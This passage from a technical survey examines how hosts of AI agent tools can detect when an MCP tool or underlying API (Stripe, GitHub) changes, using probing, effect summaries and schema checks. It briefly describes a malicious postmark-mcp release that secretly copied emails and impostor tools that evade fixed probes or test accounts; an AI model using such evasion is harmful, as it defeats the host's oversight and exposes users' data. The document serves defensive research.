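| Cancel a payment or capture part of it | 2025-03-31 | Changes the payment; creates a refund record | Changes the payment | Breaking |
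| Create a payout method | 2025-12-15, preview | Creates data | Creates data; triggers an event | Non-breaking |

The change to orders is the most serious for an approval system. A host might have run cancellations automatically because they only changed a record. In the new version, the same call also refunded the customer.

By contrast, Stripe's *One-off Invoices no longer automatically collect payment by default* (2018) describes a change that made a call do less by default. The `auto_advance` option now defaults to false, so if the caller leaves it out, the invoice stays a draft until someone moves it forward.

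The notation for effects from the GitHub case needs one more term here. If $E(r,v,a)$ is the set of effects when release $r$ of a tool sends arguments $a$ under API version $v$, then for a one-off invoice without `auto_advance`,

$$E(r,v_{\text{old}},a)=\{\text{create},\text{collect}\},$$
$$E(r,v_{\text{new}},a)=\{\text{create}\}.$$

The tool's release and the arguments are the same in both lines, so a host that stores only $r$ and $a$ with its label can't tell the lines apart.

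As with GitHub's server, reverting to an older version is the dangerous change. If a developer labeled the tool under the new version and then restored an older pin, the tool would start to collect payments again. Setting `auto_advance: false` explicitly might not prevent this, because Stripe introduced the field for invoices in the same version that changed this default. A host would have to check what an older version does with the field.

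A more recent default affects how much customers pay. Stripe has two billing modes for subscriptions, classic and flexible, which calculate prorations (partial charges and credits when a subscription changes mid-period) differently. Under Stripe's *Makes flexible billing mode the default for new subscriptions* (2025), a request with API version 2025-09-30 or later gets flexible mode unless it specifies otherwise, and a request with an older version gets classic mode. An account setting determines the mode for subscriptions that a person creates in the dashboard. An administrator who tests a subscription there may therefore see different charges from those an agent's call produces.

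The label "creates a subscription; charges the customer" would stay correct through this change. However, a host that requires approval only for charges above a set amount could still make the wrong decision if it calculated the charge under the old mode.

The default also caused ordinary breakage. In *New Stripe API Version Incompatible With Bubble Plugin*, Reece said a problem with the official Stripe plugin for Bubble, a no-code app builder, was holding up a project. Another user had run into a similar problem and linked it to the new billing default.

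Stripe marks a change as breaking to warn programmers that their code may stop working, so a host also has to check non-breaking changes for new consequences. For example, the extra event in the payout-method entry breaks no existing call, but it may send information to any address that subscribes to such events. In September 2026, Stripe also marked as non-breaking a change that saves a customer's details for Bancontact, a Belgian payment method, so that the seller can take later payments when the customer isn't present. If existing checkout calls now save those details by default, the label "takes one payment" is incomplete. If the seller has to turn saving on, the label is still accurate for those calls. An analyst would have to read more than the entry's title to find out which is true.

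### What specification histories can measure

Researchers who study many web APIs at once mostly use OpenAPI specifications, which list an API's operations, parameters and replies in a standard machine-readable format. They collect successive versions of each specification, often from public code repositories, and classify every difference between versions by fixed rules.

*How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?* (Serbout and Pautasso, 2024) examined 3,075 APIs to see whether their version numbers matched the changes made to them. In a doctoral thesis on API structure and evolution, Serbout sorts changes into more than 200 types and reports that breaking changes occur 2.44 times more often than non-breaking ones. If that means a ratio of 2.44 to 1, about 71% of changes were breaking. APIs that claimed to follow semantic versioning often broke its basic rules.

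This figure counts individual changes, while the library studies measured the share of minor and patch releases that broke a signature, which was about a fifth. One redesign that renames 100 fields can add 100 breaking changes, so the figure can look alarming by comparison. It also reflects how the researchers classified the changes, not how often developers warned their users.

Version identifiers vary too much for a host to interpret them all with one rule. *How Are Web APIs Versioned in Practice?*, a study of 603,293 specifications created from 2015 to 2023, found more than 50 formats. Some developers encode the size of a change, some the release date, and some whether the release is stable or a preview. A host would be safer storing the exact identifier string and treating any difference as a change.

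Specification histories rarely show behavioral change, because a specification describes the format of a request and its reply and need not include a refund that the request triggers on the server. Stripe could have started to refund canceled orders without changing the format of the cancellation request. Measures of API size can also miss behavioral change. Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso (2022), in *A Large-scale Empirical Assessment of Web API Size Evolution*, tracked how fast APIs change and grow, but a new default does not change the number of operations in an API.

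Many of the breaking changes that specifications do show are also unlikely to make labels wrong. If a provider removes an operation or adds a required parameter, the old call returns an error instead of doing something new. The 71% is therefore not a usable estimate of label drift, or even an upper limit on it.

### What should trigger a new analysis

A host can watch for five signs that a hosted API has changed or is about to change. The signs differ widely in which changes they would have revealed.

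| Change | Specification comparison | Changelog entry | Deprecation or sunset header | Expiry of the pin | Failed contract test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe refunds canceled orders | Unlikely | Yes | No | No | If it checks for refunds |
| One-off invoices stay drafts | If the specification records the default | Yes | No | No | If it checks for collection |
| New subscriptions use flexible billing | If the specification records the default | Yes | No | No | If it checks the amounts |
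| A new payout method triggers an event | Possibly, as a new event type | Yes, marked non-breaking | No | No | If it listens for events |
| GitHub's change without a new version | No | Only if GitHub announced it | No | No | Probably |
| End of GitHub's 2022-11-28 version | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after the switch |

A *specification comparison* takes little computation, and a host can run it every day. It would catch a new option like `purge` before a model used it, if the company updated the specification in time. It would have missed the change described in the GitHub forum post, because the specification did not match the API's real behavior.

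Changelog entries do best in the table, partly because most of the cases come from a changelog. They can't reveal a change that a company never announces. Reading them is manageable for a single tool. A tool that only creates invoices uses a few of Stripe's operations, so a host could filter the 67 entries of a major release down to those that mention invoices or payments. The filter should be broad, since a change to payment collection might not mention invoices.

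GitHub adds two headers to its responses when an API version is nearing its end. `Deprecation` gives the date the version starts closing down, and `Sunset` gives the date GitHub removes it. A client could learn from these headers that version 2022-11-28 is ending, but similar headers would not reveal any of the Stripe changes, which altered new versions without retiring old ones. The host may also miss the warning, because GitHub sends the headers to the tool's code and most hosts see only what the tool returns. Other providers may give no warning, since developers often remove operations without first marking them as deprecated.

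A host can prepare for the *expiry of a pinned version* without a message from the provider once it knows the date. It could store March 10, 2028 with every label for a tool that uses GitHub's older version, and January 21, 2027 with every label for a tool that relies on Spreedly's default. It should analyze each tool under the next version before the stored date. For Stripe there is no expiry date to store, so the host needs to watch for changes to the account default and the library.

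A *contract test* sends a known request and checks that the result is what the client expects. Developers usually check the format of the reply, which is enough to catch a missing field. To protect a consequence label, the test also has to look for effects. For the invoice case, it could work like this:

1. In a Stripe sandbox, which moves no real money, create a one-off invoice without `auto_advance`, using the API version that the tool uses now.
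2. After the time when Stripe would normally collect, check whether it has attempted a payment.
3. Repeat both steps with the version that the tool will use next.
4. If the two results differ, mark the label as stale before the upgrade.

Step 3 is easy to forget. A test pinned to the old version will keep passing however much the new version differs, even after the tool moves to the new one. If the tool doesn't send a version, the test shouldn't either, or it will miss a change in the account's default. A test run in a sandbox account may still miss such a change, because the live account may have a different default.

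Like a library's own tests, these tests find only the changes they check for. A more general test would compare the whole account before and after each call, including payments, refunds, stored files and outgoing events, and report any change the label doesn't list. This takes more work but seems worth it for a payments tool that runs automatically.

Many providers offer no dated versions, and a host that uses a remote MCP server may not know which API version the server uses. In either case, the label should record the API version as unknown. Calls that could move money or publish data should go to a person by default. For other calls, the host has to rely on repeated behavioral tests.

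## Repeated probing: tools that changed under a fixed version

A host can check whether a tool still behaves the same by repeating calls whose responses it recorded earlier. *ProbeID*, a study from October 2026, did this with 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed even though every server stayed at the same version.

The researchers picked servers that needed no login key and came from reputable publishers, pinned each to an exact version, and called only read-only tools. On the first day, they sent each test call, or *probe*, three times to see how much a tool's responses normally varied. They repeated the probes on eleven later occasions, the first after 24 hours and the last after 77 days.

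### Weather, recommendations and error messages

The study measures the difference between two responses on a scale from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different). A tool counted as changed only if its responses differed from the first recording by more than they had varied on the first day. Without this rule, 12 tools rather than four would have counted as changed after 24 hours.

| Tools | What changed | Distance from the first recording | Probable cause |
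|---|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | 1.00, about 0.5 to 0.7, and about 0.25 | New weather |
| A recommender for Amazon's AWS documentation | The recommended pages | 0.10 after a day, 1.00 from day 55 | The service behind the tool |
| Two file tools and one tool on a reference server | The wording of error messages | 1.00, 1.00 and 0.80 after a reinstall | A different version of a library |

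The weather tools returned new data, but the tools themselves may not have changed. It's less clear whether the recommender changed. Its responses grew steadily less like the first recording, while two other tools on the same server didn't change. The researchers traced this change to the documentation service but didn't find the cause. According to mcp.directory's *AWS Documentation*, the tool recommends recently added pages and pages that other users commonly view next, so its responses could change without any change to its code.

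The last three changes came from the tools' software. Between the 24-hour and 22-day tests, the researchers had to reinstall four servers from npm, in the same versions as before. Three tools then returned differently worded errors when a probe contained invalid arguments. The servers' software kit accepts two major versions of a validation library, and the reinstall brought in release 4.4.3. The researchers hadn't recorded the earlier release, so they can't prove that the library caused the changes.

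That library is probably Zod. Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK* requires Zod 3.25 or later, and Zod advises library developers to accept both versions 3 and 4. As with `postmark-mcp`, a lockfile would have kept the libraries the same. Comparing the installed libraries would have revealed the change without any probes.

Judging by their responses, all seven tools still only read data, so the label "reads data" would have stayed correct for each. Seven in 59 is therefore the rate at which responses changed, not the rate at which labels became wrong. But the reinstall shows that a tool can change under a fixed version, and another library update could change a tool's effect instead of an error message.

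The researchers excluded three more tools whose responses changed because of the test setup. One lists the directories that a file server may access. The list grew after someone renamed a folder on the researchers' machine, which left a link that the server counted as a second directory. Excluding this from a count of changed servers was reasonable, but a host should detect when a file tool's list of permitted directories grows.

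### Why any difference is a poor trigger

In a larger test with a simpler comparison, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues repeated recorded calls to live servers (*DynamicMCPBench*, 2026). Of the 938 calls that completed, across 113 servers, only 33% returned the same result as before. Nearly all the others succeeded but returned a different result, and 0.4% failed because the interface had changed or the data had disappeared.

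Results varied widely by subject: 90% of calls to developer tools matched, compared with 19% of calls to science and health tools. Legal servers accounted for 46% of the calls, so the overall figure might be quite different with another mix. Even so, a host that re-analyzed a tool whenever its response changed would do so constantly, mostly because of new data.

Another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. If all of these were permanent failures, 26% of calls would be broken. A host should therefore treat a failed probe as missing evidence, since it shows neither that the tool changed nor that the label is still right.

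The servers in the *ProbeID* census were unusually dependable. Of the 18 that the researchers tried, 16 started, and all 16 remained reachable for eleven weeks. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* had to exclude more servers for never starting than for any other reason, nearly three times as many as for needing credentials. It also cites an audit of internet-facing servers in which 41.6% disappeared within three days.

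### How the method works

ProbeID is also the name of the study's method for checking a tool. The researchers designed it for a host that has to choose between a trusted tool and impostors that copy its description. It also works when there is only one candidate, such as a tool that the host already uses and wants to re-check:

1. When the host first accepts the tool, it generates up to 512 valid calls from the input schema. These include extreme values, each listed option, and calls with and without optional fields. The host stores the calls with the tool's responses.
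2. It removes fields that normally vary, such as timestamps, dates and request IDs, then sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals.
3. It repeats the calls to measure the tool's *self distance*, which is how much its responses differ when nothing has changed.
4. Later, it picks a random subset of the stored calls in secret, sends them to the tool and cleans the new responses in the same way.
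5. It gives each pair of old and new responses a distance from 0 to 1 and takes the average.
6. It accepts the tool if the average is close enough to the self distance. Otherwise it abstains, and a person or another check has to decide. If there are several candidates, the closest one must also beat the next by a clear gap.

A variant sends the probes in batches and stops once the result is clear. It can accept the tool, refuse it or report that the check was inconclusive.

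The random choice in step 4 matters because an impostor with advance access to the probes could answer those calls correctly and behave differently on all others. When the researchers tested an impostor that had access to a fixed set of probes, no number of probes could distinguish it from the real tool.

Step 2 reduces false alarms but can hide a real change. For example, it drops any field called `date`, so if `archive_invoice` returned the planned deletion date there, ProbeID would miss a change from "never" to "in 90 days".

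### How many probes it takes

*ProbeID* gives a number of probes that is enough to identify the right tool with a chosen level of confidence:

$$m > \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2(n+k)}{\delta}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of probes sent to each candidate, $n$ is the number of tools originally in the registry, and $k$ is the number of impostors added to it, so there are at most $n+k$ candidates. The permitted chance of failure is $\delta$. The *margin*, $\gamma$, is the smallest gap between the right tool's expected distance from the recording and any wrong tool's.

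The formula follows from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. If a host averages $m$ independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the average is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. The right tool will have the lowest score if every average is off by less than half the margin, so the researchers set $\epsilon=\gamma/2$. They then add up the chance of failure over all the candidates and require

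$$2(n+k)e^{-m\gamma^2/2} \le \delta.$$

Solving this for $m$ gives the bound, apart from the borderline case of equality.

For nine candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is $\ln 360\approx 5.89$. With a margin of 0.5, the bound is $8\times5.89\approx47.1$, so 48 probes are enough. With a margin of 0.1, the bound is $200\times5.89$, or about 1,180 probes. Doubling the candidates to 18 raises the 48 probes only to 53, but the host has to send them to twice as many tools.

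A host that re-checks a single tool needs somewhat fewer probes. The study's rule for one candidate gives the same formula with $n+k=1$, which yields 30 probes for a margin of 0.5 and 738 for a margin of 0.1. The margin here is how far the changed tool's expected distance exceeds the self distance.

These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- The recorded responses came from a trustworthy tool.
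- The right tool is among the candidates, if there are several.
- The host draws the probes at random, and one call doesn't affect the response to the next.
- Every wrong tool differs from the right one by at least $\gamma$ on the kinds of calls in the stored set.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody knows a change's margin before it happens. A host can only choose a number of probes and calculate the smallest margin they would reliably catch. With 512 probes, the single-tool rule has at least a 95% chance of catching a change with a margin above about 0.12.

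Rare changes fall below that. In a test with 22 tools on local servers, the researchers altered the responses to one input in 20. Even with all 512 probes, the rule accepted 14 of the altered tools. A stricter rule they added later caught all of them, but it also rejected every legitimate update they tested that changed a response.

### Wrong results in an agent's work

To see whether the checks would help an agent, the researchers ran 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced each server with one that had the same tool definitions but returned some wrong values. They then sent the agent's calls to the original server to find out which results were wrong.

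| Check before each use | Limit on probes per check | Wrong results | Tasks affected | Total probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| ProbeID's distance | 512 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
| Exact equality | 32 | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

The benchmark's success score was perfect with and without the checks, so it did not show that the agent was using wrong numbers. The checks raised no false alarms with the original servers.

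All of the wrong results that got past the checks came from two tools whose replacements no probe detected. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the user has stored under a name. The probes used invented names, so the original and the replacement both reported that the matrix didn't exist. The other tool takes a list of unit conversions. The probe generator could produce only seven different calls for it, and none used a conversion that the replacement got wrong. Both replacements had a distance of 0, so repeating the same probes could not have caught them.

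A developer who knows the tool could write better probes for both, such as one that stores a matrix before asking for its determinant. But a host that re-checks hundreds of tools will probably have to rely on generated probes.

### Exact equality and noisy responses

The exact-equality comparison in the table's last row counts two cleaned responses as different if anything in them differs. It did about as well as ProbeID's distance with roughly a fifteenth of the probe calls. ProbeID's distance depends on how much of the response differs, so one wrong field out of six scores about 0.17, while exact equality scores it as 1. The larger score greatly reduces the number of probes required, because that number depends on the square of the margin. In repeated random draws from the stored probes, exact equality needed 64 probes to catch all eight replacements that the probes could expose, while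 ProbeID's distance needed 512.

Equality does badly when normal responses vary. In a separate test, the researchers added ten changing fields that the cleaning step didn't recognize. With four impostors present, equality picked the right tool in 8.3% of cases, compared with 95.0% for ProbeID's distance. When many of the values themselves varied, the best method was adapted from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares two sets of outputs to test whether an online service still runs the same language model. A host could use equality for tools with a self distance of zero and a more tolerant measure for the rest.

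The study's most favorable result is weaker evidence about which measure to use, because the impostors in this benchmark were fairly easy to spot for any method that looked at their responses. With eight impostors, ProbeID picked the right tool in 95.6% of cases, while methods that read only the descriptions did no better than guessing because all the descriptions were the same. But in a similar test with four impostors, a method that compared only the type and length of the responses reached 92.7%, against 95.2% for ProbeID.

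The census was a harder test. The researchers applied the equality rule, with up to 32 probes per tool, to the final set of responses, and it accepted four of the seven tools that had changed. Three of those four had only one stored probe. With one probe, the rule's threshold is higher than the maximum distance, so it accepts anything. A host should report such a check as inconclusive, not as a pass.

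### Effects that don't appear in the response

A tool can start doing something extra without changing its responses. The malicious `postmark-mcp` release gave no sign of the hidden copy in its responses. Once the cleaning step had removed the message ID, its responses could have matched the clean release's on every probe. *ProbeID* acknowledges that a tool could leak a user's message history and still pass.

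Their distance has a place for effects, since it can compare the changes a call makes as well as what it returns. But the host has to observe those changes, and otherwise this part is empty. Several research systems show how a host could fill it:

- *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, runs tools in a sandbox and records changes to the workspace along with each tool's output.
- *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that logs the requests an MCP server sends to outside services, including their parameters.
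- *MCPShield* (2026) periodically looks for signs such as a new internet domain, a file write or a new process, and a language model then judges how serious the change is.

A check for new domains would have missed the hidden copy in `postmark-mcp`, but a log of the full requests should have shown the extra address. This kind of monitoring works only for a server that the host can run in its own sandbox, because the host can't see what a server run by someone else sends or stores.

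### Tools that are unsafe to call again

Every tool in the census was read-only, because repeating a write can do damage, such as paying a bill twice. Kamiński and colleagues also never repeated calls to servers that could change stored data. The evidence on repeated probing therefore comes mostly from tools whose mistakes do the least harm. Accurate labels matter most for tools that can change data, and these are the hardest to re-check.

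Test accounts are a partial answer, because earlier probes can change the results of later ones. *ProbeID* tested a counter that went up by one on each call and an impostor that went up by two. When the probes shared one running copy of the server, earlier calls had already raised the count, so even the real counter didn't match its own recording, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When each set of probes started with a fresh copy, ProbeID identified the right counter every time.

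A fresh copy also let ProbeID detect a change in how a tool writes data. The researchers built a storage tool that replaced old values with new ones and an impostor that silently ignored the new ones. Probes that wrote a value, updated it and read it back distinguished the two in every trial. A host could test `archive_invoice` similarly by creating an invoice in a test account, archiving it and checking that the original is still there.

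These were small tools running on the researchers' own machines, and the impostors weren't designed to detect tests. A malicious server could behave harmlessly in any account that looks like a test account. Some services don't offer test accounts, and those that do may let their settings differ from the live account's, as Stripe does with the default API version.

*Recorded replays* avoid a second write by returning the stored result of the first. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for agent runs whose replay mode returns recorded tool results and stops if the run departs from the recording. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) sends reads to the live service again but takes the results of completed writes from a log. Both methods are useful for re-running an agent safely, but neither can reveal that a write tool has changed, because the replay doesn't call that tool.

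A host can learn more from a recording if it replays the remote service's replies instead of the tool's. It would run the new release of the server in a sandbox, give it the stored replies and compare its requests with those of the old release. Kim and Kang's tests worked similarly, with local programs in place of GitHub and Azure. This method could have revealed both GitHub's changed default and the hidden copy in `postmark-mcp` without creating a repository or sending an email. If the new release sends a request that has no stored reply, the test may have to stop, but the unfamiliar request is a good reason to re-analyze the tool. The method would still miss a change at the remote service, because the replies come from the old recording.

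### Probing as a re-analysis trigger

A response that changes by more than a tool's normal variation is a good *re-analysis trigger*, but it doesn't show that the label is wrong. When the researchers reworded error messages in a test, ProbeID refused all 16 tools whose responses changed, though the tools' effects were the same. After such a change, the host should mark the label as stale, find out what changed and record new responses if the label still holds. A matching response gives no reason to discard the label, but it can't replace the digest checks on the definition and code.

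Bharti points out that nobody has measured how often live tools need re-checking, since the registry data cover only published descriptions. Three of the seven changes in the census appeared after a reinstall, which suggests probing after every reinstall, even at the same version. A remote service can change without a reinstall, so it also needs regular checks.

Those checks can be slow. Probing a weather tool 96 times took about four minutes, though all 512 probes of a typical local tool took about two-thirds of a second. A host could check local tools whenever they start and slow remote ones every night.

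Probing carries a risk even for tools labeled read-only, because the host relies on that label to decide that the probes are safe. If such a tool has started to delete a record on each call, 512 probes could delete 512 records. The host should use a test account where it can, and send the probes in small batches so that it can stop at the first sign of a change. In the researchers' tests on local tools, the batch version needed only eight probes on average to refuse a tool whose every response had changed. But if the tool deletes records and still returns the same responses, the host won't detect the change unless it also checks the records.

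## Re-analyzing each release: source-derived effect summaries

When a digest changes or a probe gets a new response, a host still has to decide whether an earlier approval covers the new release. Kim and Kang propose deciding this separately for each call by analyzing the release's source code. They call their method *formation-consistent dispatch* because it limits each call to what the host allowed when the model formed that call.

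The method depends on an *effect profile*, which a person writes for one path through a tool's code, from the function that receives the call to the operation that has the effect. A profile specifies the code structure it can interpret, the arguments it supports, the effects it models, its assumptions about everything outside that code, and when the analysis has to stop. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles, one each for GitHub's server, Azure's server, the reference Git server and DBHub.

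### From source code to rules

The analysis of a new release works like this:

1. A program finds the code path that the profile covers and extracts the relevant facts. For GitHub's server, the main fact is the value the code uses when `private` is missing.
2. The program lists the functions this code calls and compares them with a list that a person has reviewed. If it finds an unreviewed function, it refuses to register the release.
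3. It turns the facts into an *effect summary*, an ordered set of rules. For given arguments, the rules return the effects the call may have, a refusal by the tool, or "unknown".
4. A second process repeats the work from the registered source code. The release goes no further unless the two results match.
5. When the model forms a call, the host applies the rules to its actual arguments and compares the effects with what the approval allows. If they all fit, the host issues a certificate for that call and that release.

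The host repeats only step 5 for each call. Each effect in a summary includes the operation, the account it runs under, its destination and how widely it exposes the result.

The second process can catch a summary that someone altered or generated from the wrong code. But neither process can catch a mistake in the profile, because both use the same one.

### The containment rule

As before, $E(r,a)$ is the set of effects that release $r$ may have when it receives arguments $a$. If $S(r,a)$ is the set in the summary and $C$ is the set the approval allows, the call is safe to run when

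$$E(r,a)\subseteq S(r,a)\subseteq C.$$

A human reviewer has to judge whether the first inclusion holds, meaning that the profile covers every relevant effect the code can have, within the profile's stated limits. A program checks the second inclusion by applying the rules. If the reviewer misses an effect, the program will still issue a certificate.

For `create_repository`, the value of `private` that a release uses is

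$$p(r,a)=\begin{cases}a_{\text{private}} & \text{if the call sets it}\\ d_r & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $d_{1.3.0}=\text{false}$ and $d_{1.4.0}=\text{true}$. The summary gives a private repository if $p$ is true and a public one if it is false. Suppose the model forms a call with only a name under 1.4.0. $C$ then allows the creation of that repository, as long as it is private. So $S(1.4.0,a)\subseteq C$, but $S(1.3.0,a)\not\subseteq C$. If the call sets `private` to true, both releases pass.

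A new release can behave differently and still satisfy the rule. For example, if an approval lets a tool write anywhere in one folder, a release that adds a log file there is still covered by that approval. If the summary returns "unknown", the host can keep the call on the original release, ask a person to review the new one, or have the model form a new call.

Kim and Kang use the rule for calls waiting to run, but a host could also use the summaries to choose approval tiers. The host would apply the current release's rules to each new call and ask a person to approve the call whenever the result includes an effect such as publishing. It wouldn't have to rewrite labels after each release, as long as the profile still fit the code.

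### Thirty-two releases of four servers

Kim and Kang ran the profiles on 32 official releases. Twenty-nine needed no profile changes. In the other three, DBHub's developers had moved the code that classifies database commands to different modules. The program no longer recognized the code, so it escalated those releases to a person.

| Profile | What the analysis found in eight releases | What the researchers compared it with |
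|---|---|---|
| Reference Git | Four allow the file write, four reject it | The server's actual behavior |
| DBHub | Four allow the database change, one rejects it, three escalated | The server's actual behavior, for five releases |
| GitHub | Four default to public, four to private | A separate analysis of the source |
| Azure | Four always request public access, four have the new option | A separate analysis of the source |

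All 29 automatic results agreed with the comparison. But Kim and Kang chose releases around known changes, so 29 out of 32 is how often they could reuse a profile near a change they already understood, not a success rate for tools in general.

The GitHub and Azure tests were stricter in one respect, because Kim and Kang built each profile from two releases, froze it, and picked eight other releases from version tags and commit records before reading their source. The profiles needed no edits for any of the 16 releases. The Git and DBHub comparisons are stronger evidence about effects because the researchers ran those servers, whereas two analyses of the same source could share a misunderstanding.

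The DBHub escalations also show how much upkeep a profile may need. The analysis stopped because code had moved between files, which needn't change what a call does. Stopping is safe, but later releases with the new layout will also escalate until someone updates the profile.

Kim and Kang added the check for unreviewed functions after these tests and tested it separately. They inserted 12 calls that used files, the network or other programs, and the check rejected all of them. It accepted four edits that only added comments. They also made seven subtler edits to the Git and DBHub code, such as moving a safety check so that it ran after the dangerous command. The analysis either still classified the command as dangerous or blocked the code from being registered.

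The function check records which functions the code calls, but not how often it calls them or with what values. The hidden line in `postmark-mcp` only added a field to an existing message, so this check would have missed it. The rest of the analysis could have caught it only if the profile covered recipients.

### Six pending calls, four policies

To compare this method with simpler policies, Kim and Kang prepared six calls to `create_repository` under version 1.4.0 and got approval for each. Three set `private` to true, and three gave only a name. They then retired 1.4.0, leaving 1.3.0 as the only release that could run the calls.

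| Policy | Completed, with `private: true` | Completed, with only a name | Calls that need new approval | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning to 1.4.0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Refuse every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Allow every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Check each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

Exact pinning and blanket refusal were safe but discarded three approvals that still held. Blanket approval led to three requests for public repositories that nobody had approved. Only the call-by-call check distinguished the approvals that still held from those that would have led to these requests.

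These results show that the prototype makes the distinction with GitHub's unmodified code. Anyone who knew the two defaults could have predicted them, though, and we can't estimate from six calls how many prompts the method would avoid in practice. How much a host gains depends on how often releases change while calls are waiting, and on how many of those calls remain safe.

### Why a waiting call keeps its original authority

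A call can run on a different release only if the host named that release when the model formed the call. If $A_0$ is the set of releases the call may use at that point and $A_t$ is the set at a later time $t$, then

$$A_t\subseteq A_0.$$

$A_0$ contains the original release and at most one successor. The host can remove a release from the set if its certificate expires or someone revokes it, but can't add releases.

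This can seem too strict. In one test, Kim and Kang issued a valid certificate for version 1.5.0 of GitHub's server after the model had formed a call under 1.4.0. In three trials, the old call never ran on 1.5.0, although a new call always did. When the host had recorded 1.5.0 as the successor at the start, the old call ran on it in all three trials.

Kim and Kang's reason is that a security team may have approved particular code, its configuration and the credentials it can use, as well as its effects. A certificate issued later shows that another release is compatible, but not that anyone agreed to let that release handle this call.

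They acknowledge that an organization could instead approve any future release that meets the same limits on effects. This broader rule seems reasonable for a host whose labels describe only effects, and it would require fewer approvals. But it relies more on the profile, since nobody would have considered the particular release when giving the approval.

The old release has priority for as long as it can run the call. It retires in stages:

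1. The host stops offering the release for new calls, but existing calls can still run on it.
2. The release stops accepting calls and finishes those it has already accepted.
3. The host marks the release as retired once it knows the outcome of every accepted call. A waiting call can then move to its recorded successor. If it has none, the host rejects it.

The last stage protects against duplicate effects. If the connection drops just after a payment tool accepts a call, the payment may have gone through, and sending the call to the new release could pay the bill twice. In Kim and Kang's design, the old release stays in the second stage until someone determines what happened.

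A simpler design might switch to the successor whenever the old release becomes unreachable. Kim and Kang tested this while the old release still had a call in progress, and it switched too early in all 20 trials. Their own design stopped every time. Its prototype can record only one successor, so if two new releases come out during a long wait and the first has also been retired, the call needs a new approval.

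### Overhead and unlisted inputs

The checks add little time to a call on a single machine. Binding the call to its definition took about 0.03 milliseconds, and checking the identity of the code just before the effect typically took another 0.3. On three cloud machines that shared one registry of releases, the median delay was about 10 milliseconds when calls came one at a time. With 32 calls at once, the system handled about 63% as many requests as an unprotected one. If the registry is unavailable, no new calls run.

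These figures leave out the work of writing and reviewing profiles, for which Kim and Kang give no hours, and of listing everything that can change a call's effects. The operator has to register the program, its configuration, feature flags, dependencies and any remote services. A change to a listed item creates a new identity, which needs its own evidence. If the operator forgets an item, it can change without the host detecting it.

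A remote service must have a fixed revision or a contract version that the operator can enforce. Stripe's dated API versions might meet this requirement, but a storage provider with an unversioned API wouldn't. The method therefore couldn't rule out that `archive_invoice` loses files after 90 days because the provider has started to empty archive folders. For GitHub, the profile covers the code only up to the request to create a repository, and GitHub's handling of that request is an assumption.

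The method also needs the source code and control over which release handles each call. Someone who connects to another company's server usually has neither, so that company would have to run the checks.

Profiles cover only a small part of what a tool can do. DBHub's profile, for example, covers single `SELECT` queries, commands that read a database setting, and commands that change one particular setting. Other statements get the label "unknown". A host with 300 tools might need 300 profiles or more, so it makes sense to start with the tools that can cause serious harm and would otherwise run automatically.

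### A schema check that needs no profile

Ameur and colleagues tested a rule that takes less work to apply and checks only the input schema. An approval remains valid after an update if the new schema allows no new argument values or combinations of values. By default, the rule treats every argument as one that could carry authority, so nobody has to write a profile or label the fields.

The paper's example is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.35 added an argument called `shell`, which selects the program that interprets a command. Every old call still worked, but an approval for commands written for one interpreter no longer determined what could run. The rule would require a new approval here. It also requires one when a default changes, so it should catch the rollback of GitHub's server, although it would suspend the whole tool, including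 calls that set `private` to true.

The researchers compared several rules on 604 releases of 39 servers, all published within a 21-month period:

| When the host asks again about an existing tool | Requests |
|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| A schema change that could break old calls | 617 |
| A schema change that could allow new values | 645 |

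The last two rules trigger requests about equally often, but for different changes. The compatibility rule would have silently accepted 412 updates that allowed new values. The servers weren't a random sample, and nobody has measured how many of the 645 requests a user would consider unnecessary.

This rule checks what a caller may send, while Kim and Kang's method checks what the code does with it. A developer could release code that deletes files, make the schema slightly narrower and keep the old approval. A rule that reacts to every change would trigger a new approval request because the schema had narrowed. A host that adopts the less demanding rule should therefore combine it with a digest of the code where it can.

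### Labels that language models write

Language models could do some of the work of writing labels. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) had models read the code and documentation of 296 popular MCP servers and list the capabilities each one needs, such as reading files, deleting files or using the network. One model wrote five drafts for each server, and a second combined them. Generating two sets of lists for all the servers cost $99.25, so repeating the analysis for each release would be affordable.

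The models' lists were fairly accurate. Two researchers spent eight hours each, or about 20 minutes a server, writing their own lists for 48 servers. The models agreed with 96.5% of the researchers' yes-or-no decisions, but only 28 of the 48 lists matched exactly. The 96.5% includes many easy decisions, such as whether a database server needs a camera. Most of the mismatches were capabilities the models had left out, which is the more dangerous mistake for a label.

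Bühler and colleagues also report 80.9% accuracy, as judged by the servers' own developers. They sent lists to 96 projects, most of which didn't reply. The figure is consistent with 17 acceptances and four rejections, so it could easily be far off.

These lists describe one copy of each server, so they don't show whether the models would detect a new capability in the next release. They also cover a whole server rather than a single tool or call. Bühler and colleagues use them to restrict the server in a sandbox, which offers some protection after an update because it blocks connections to addresses outside the list. But the sandbox wouldn't have stopped `postmark-mcp`, which sent the hidden copies through a service it was allowed to use.

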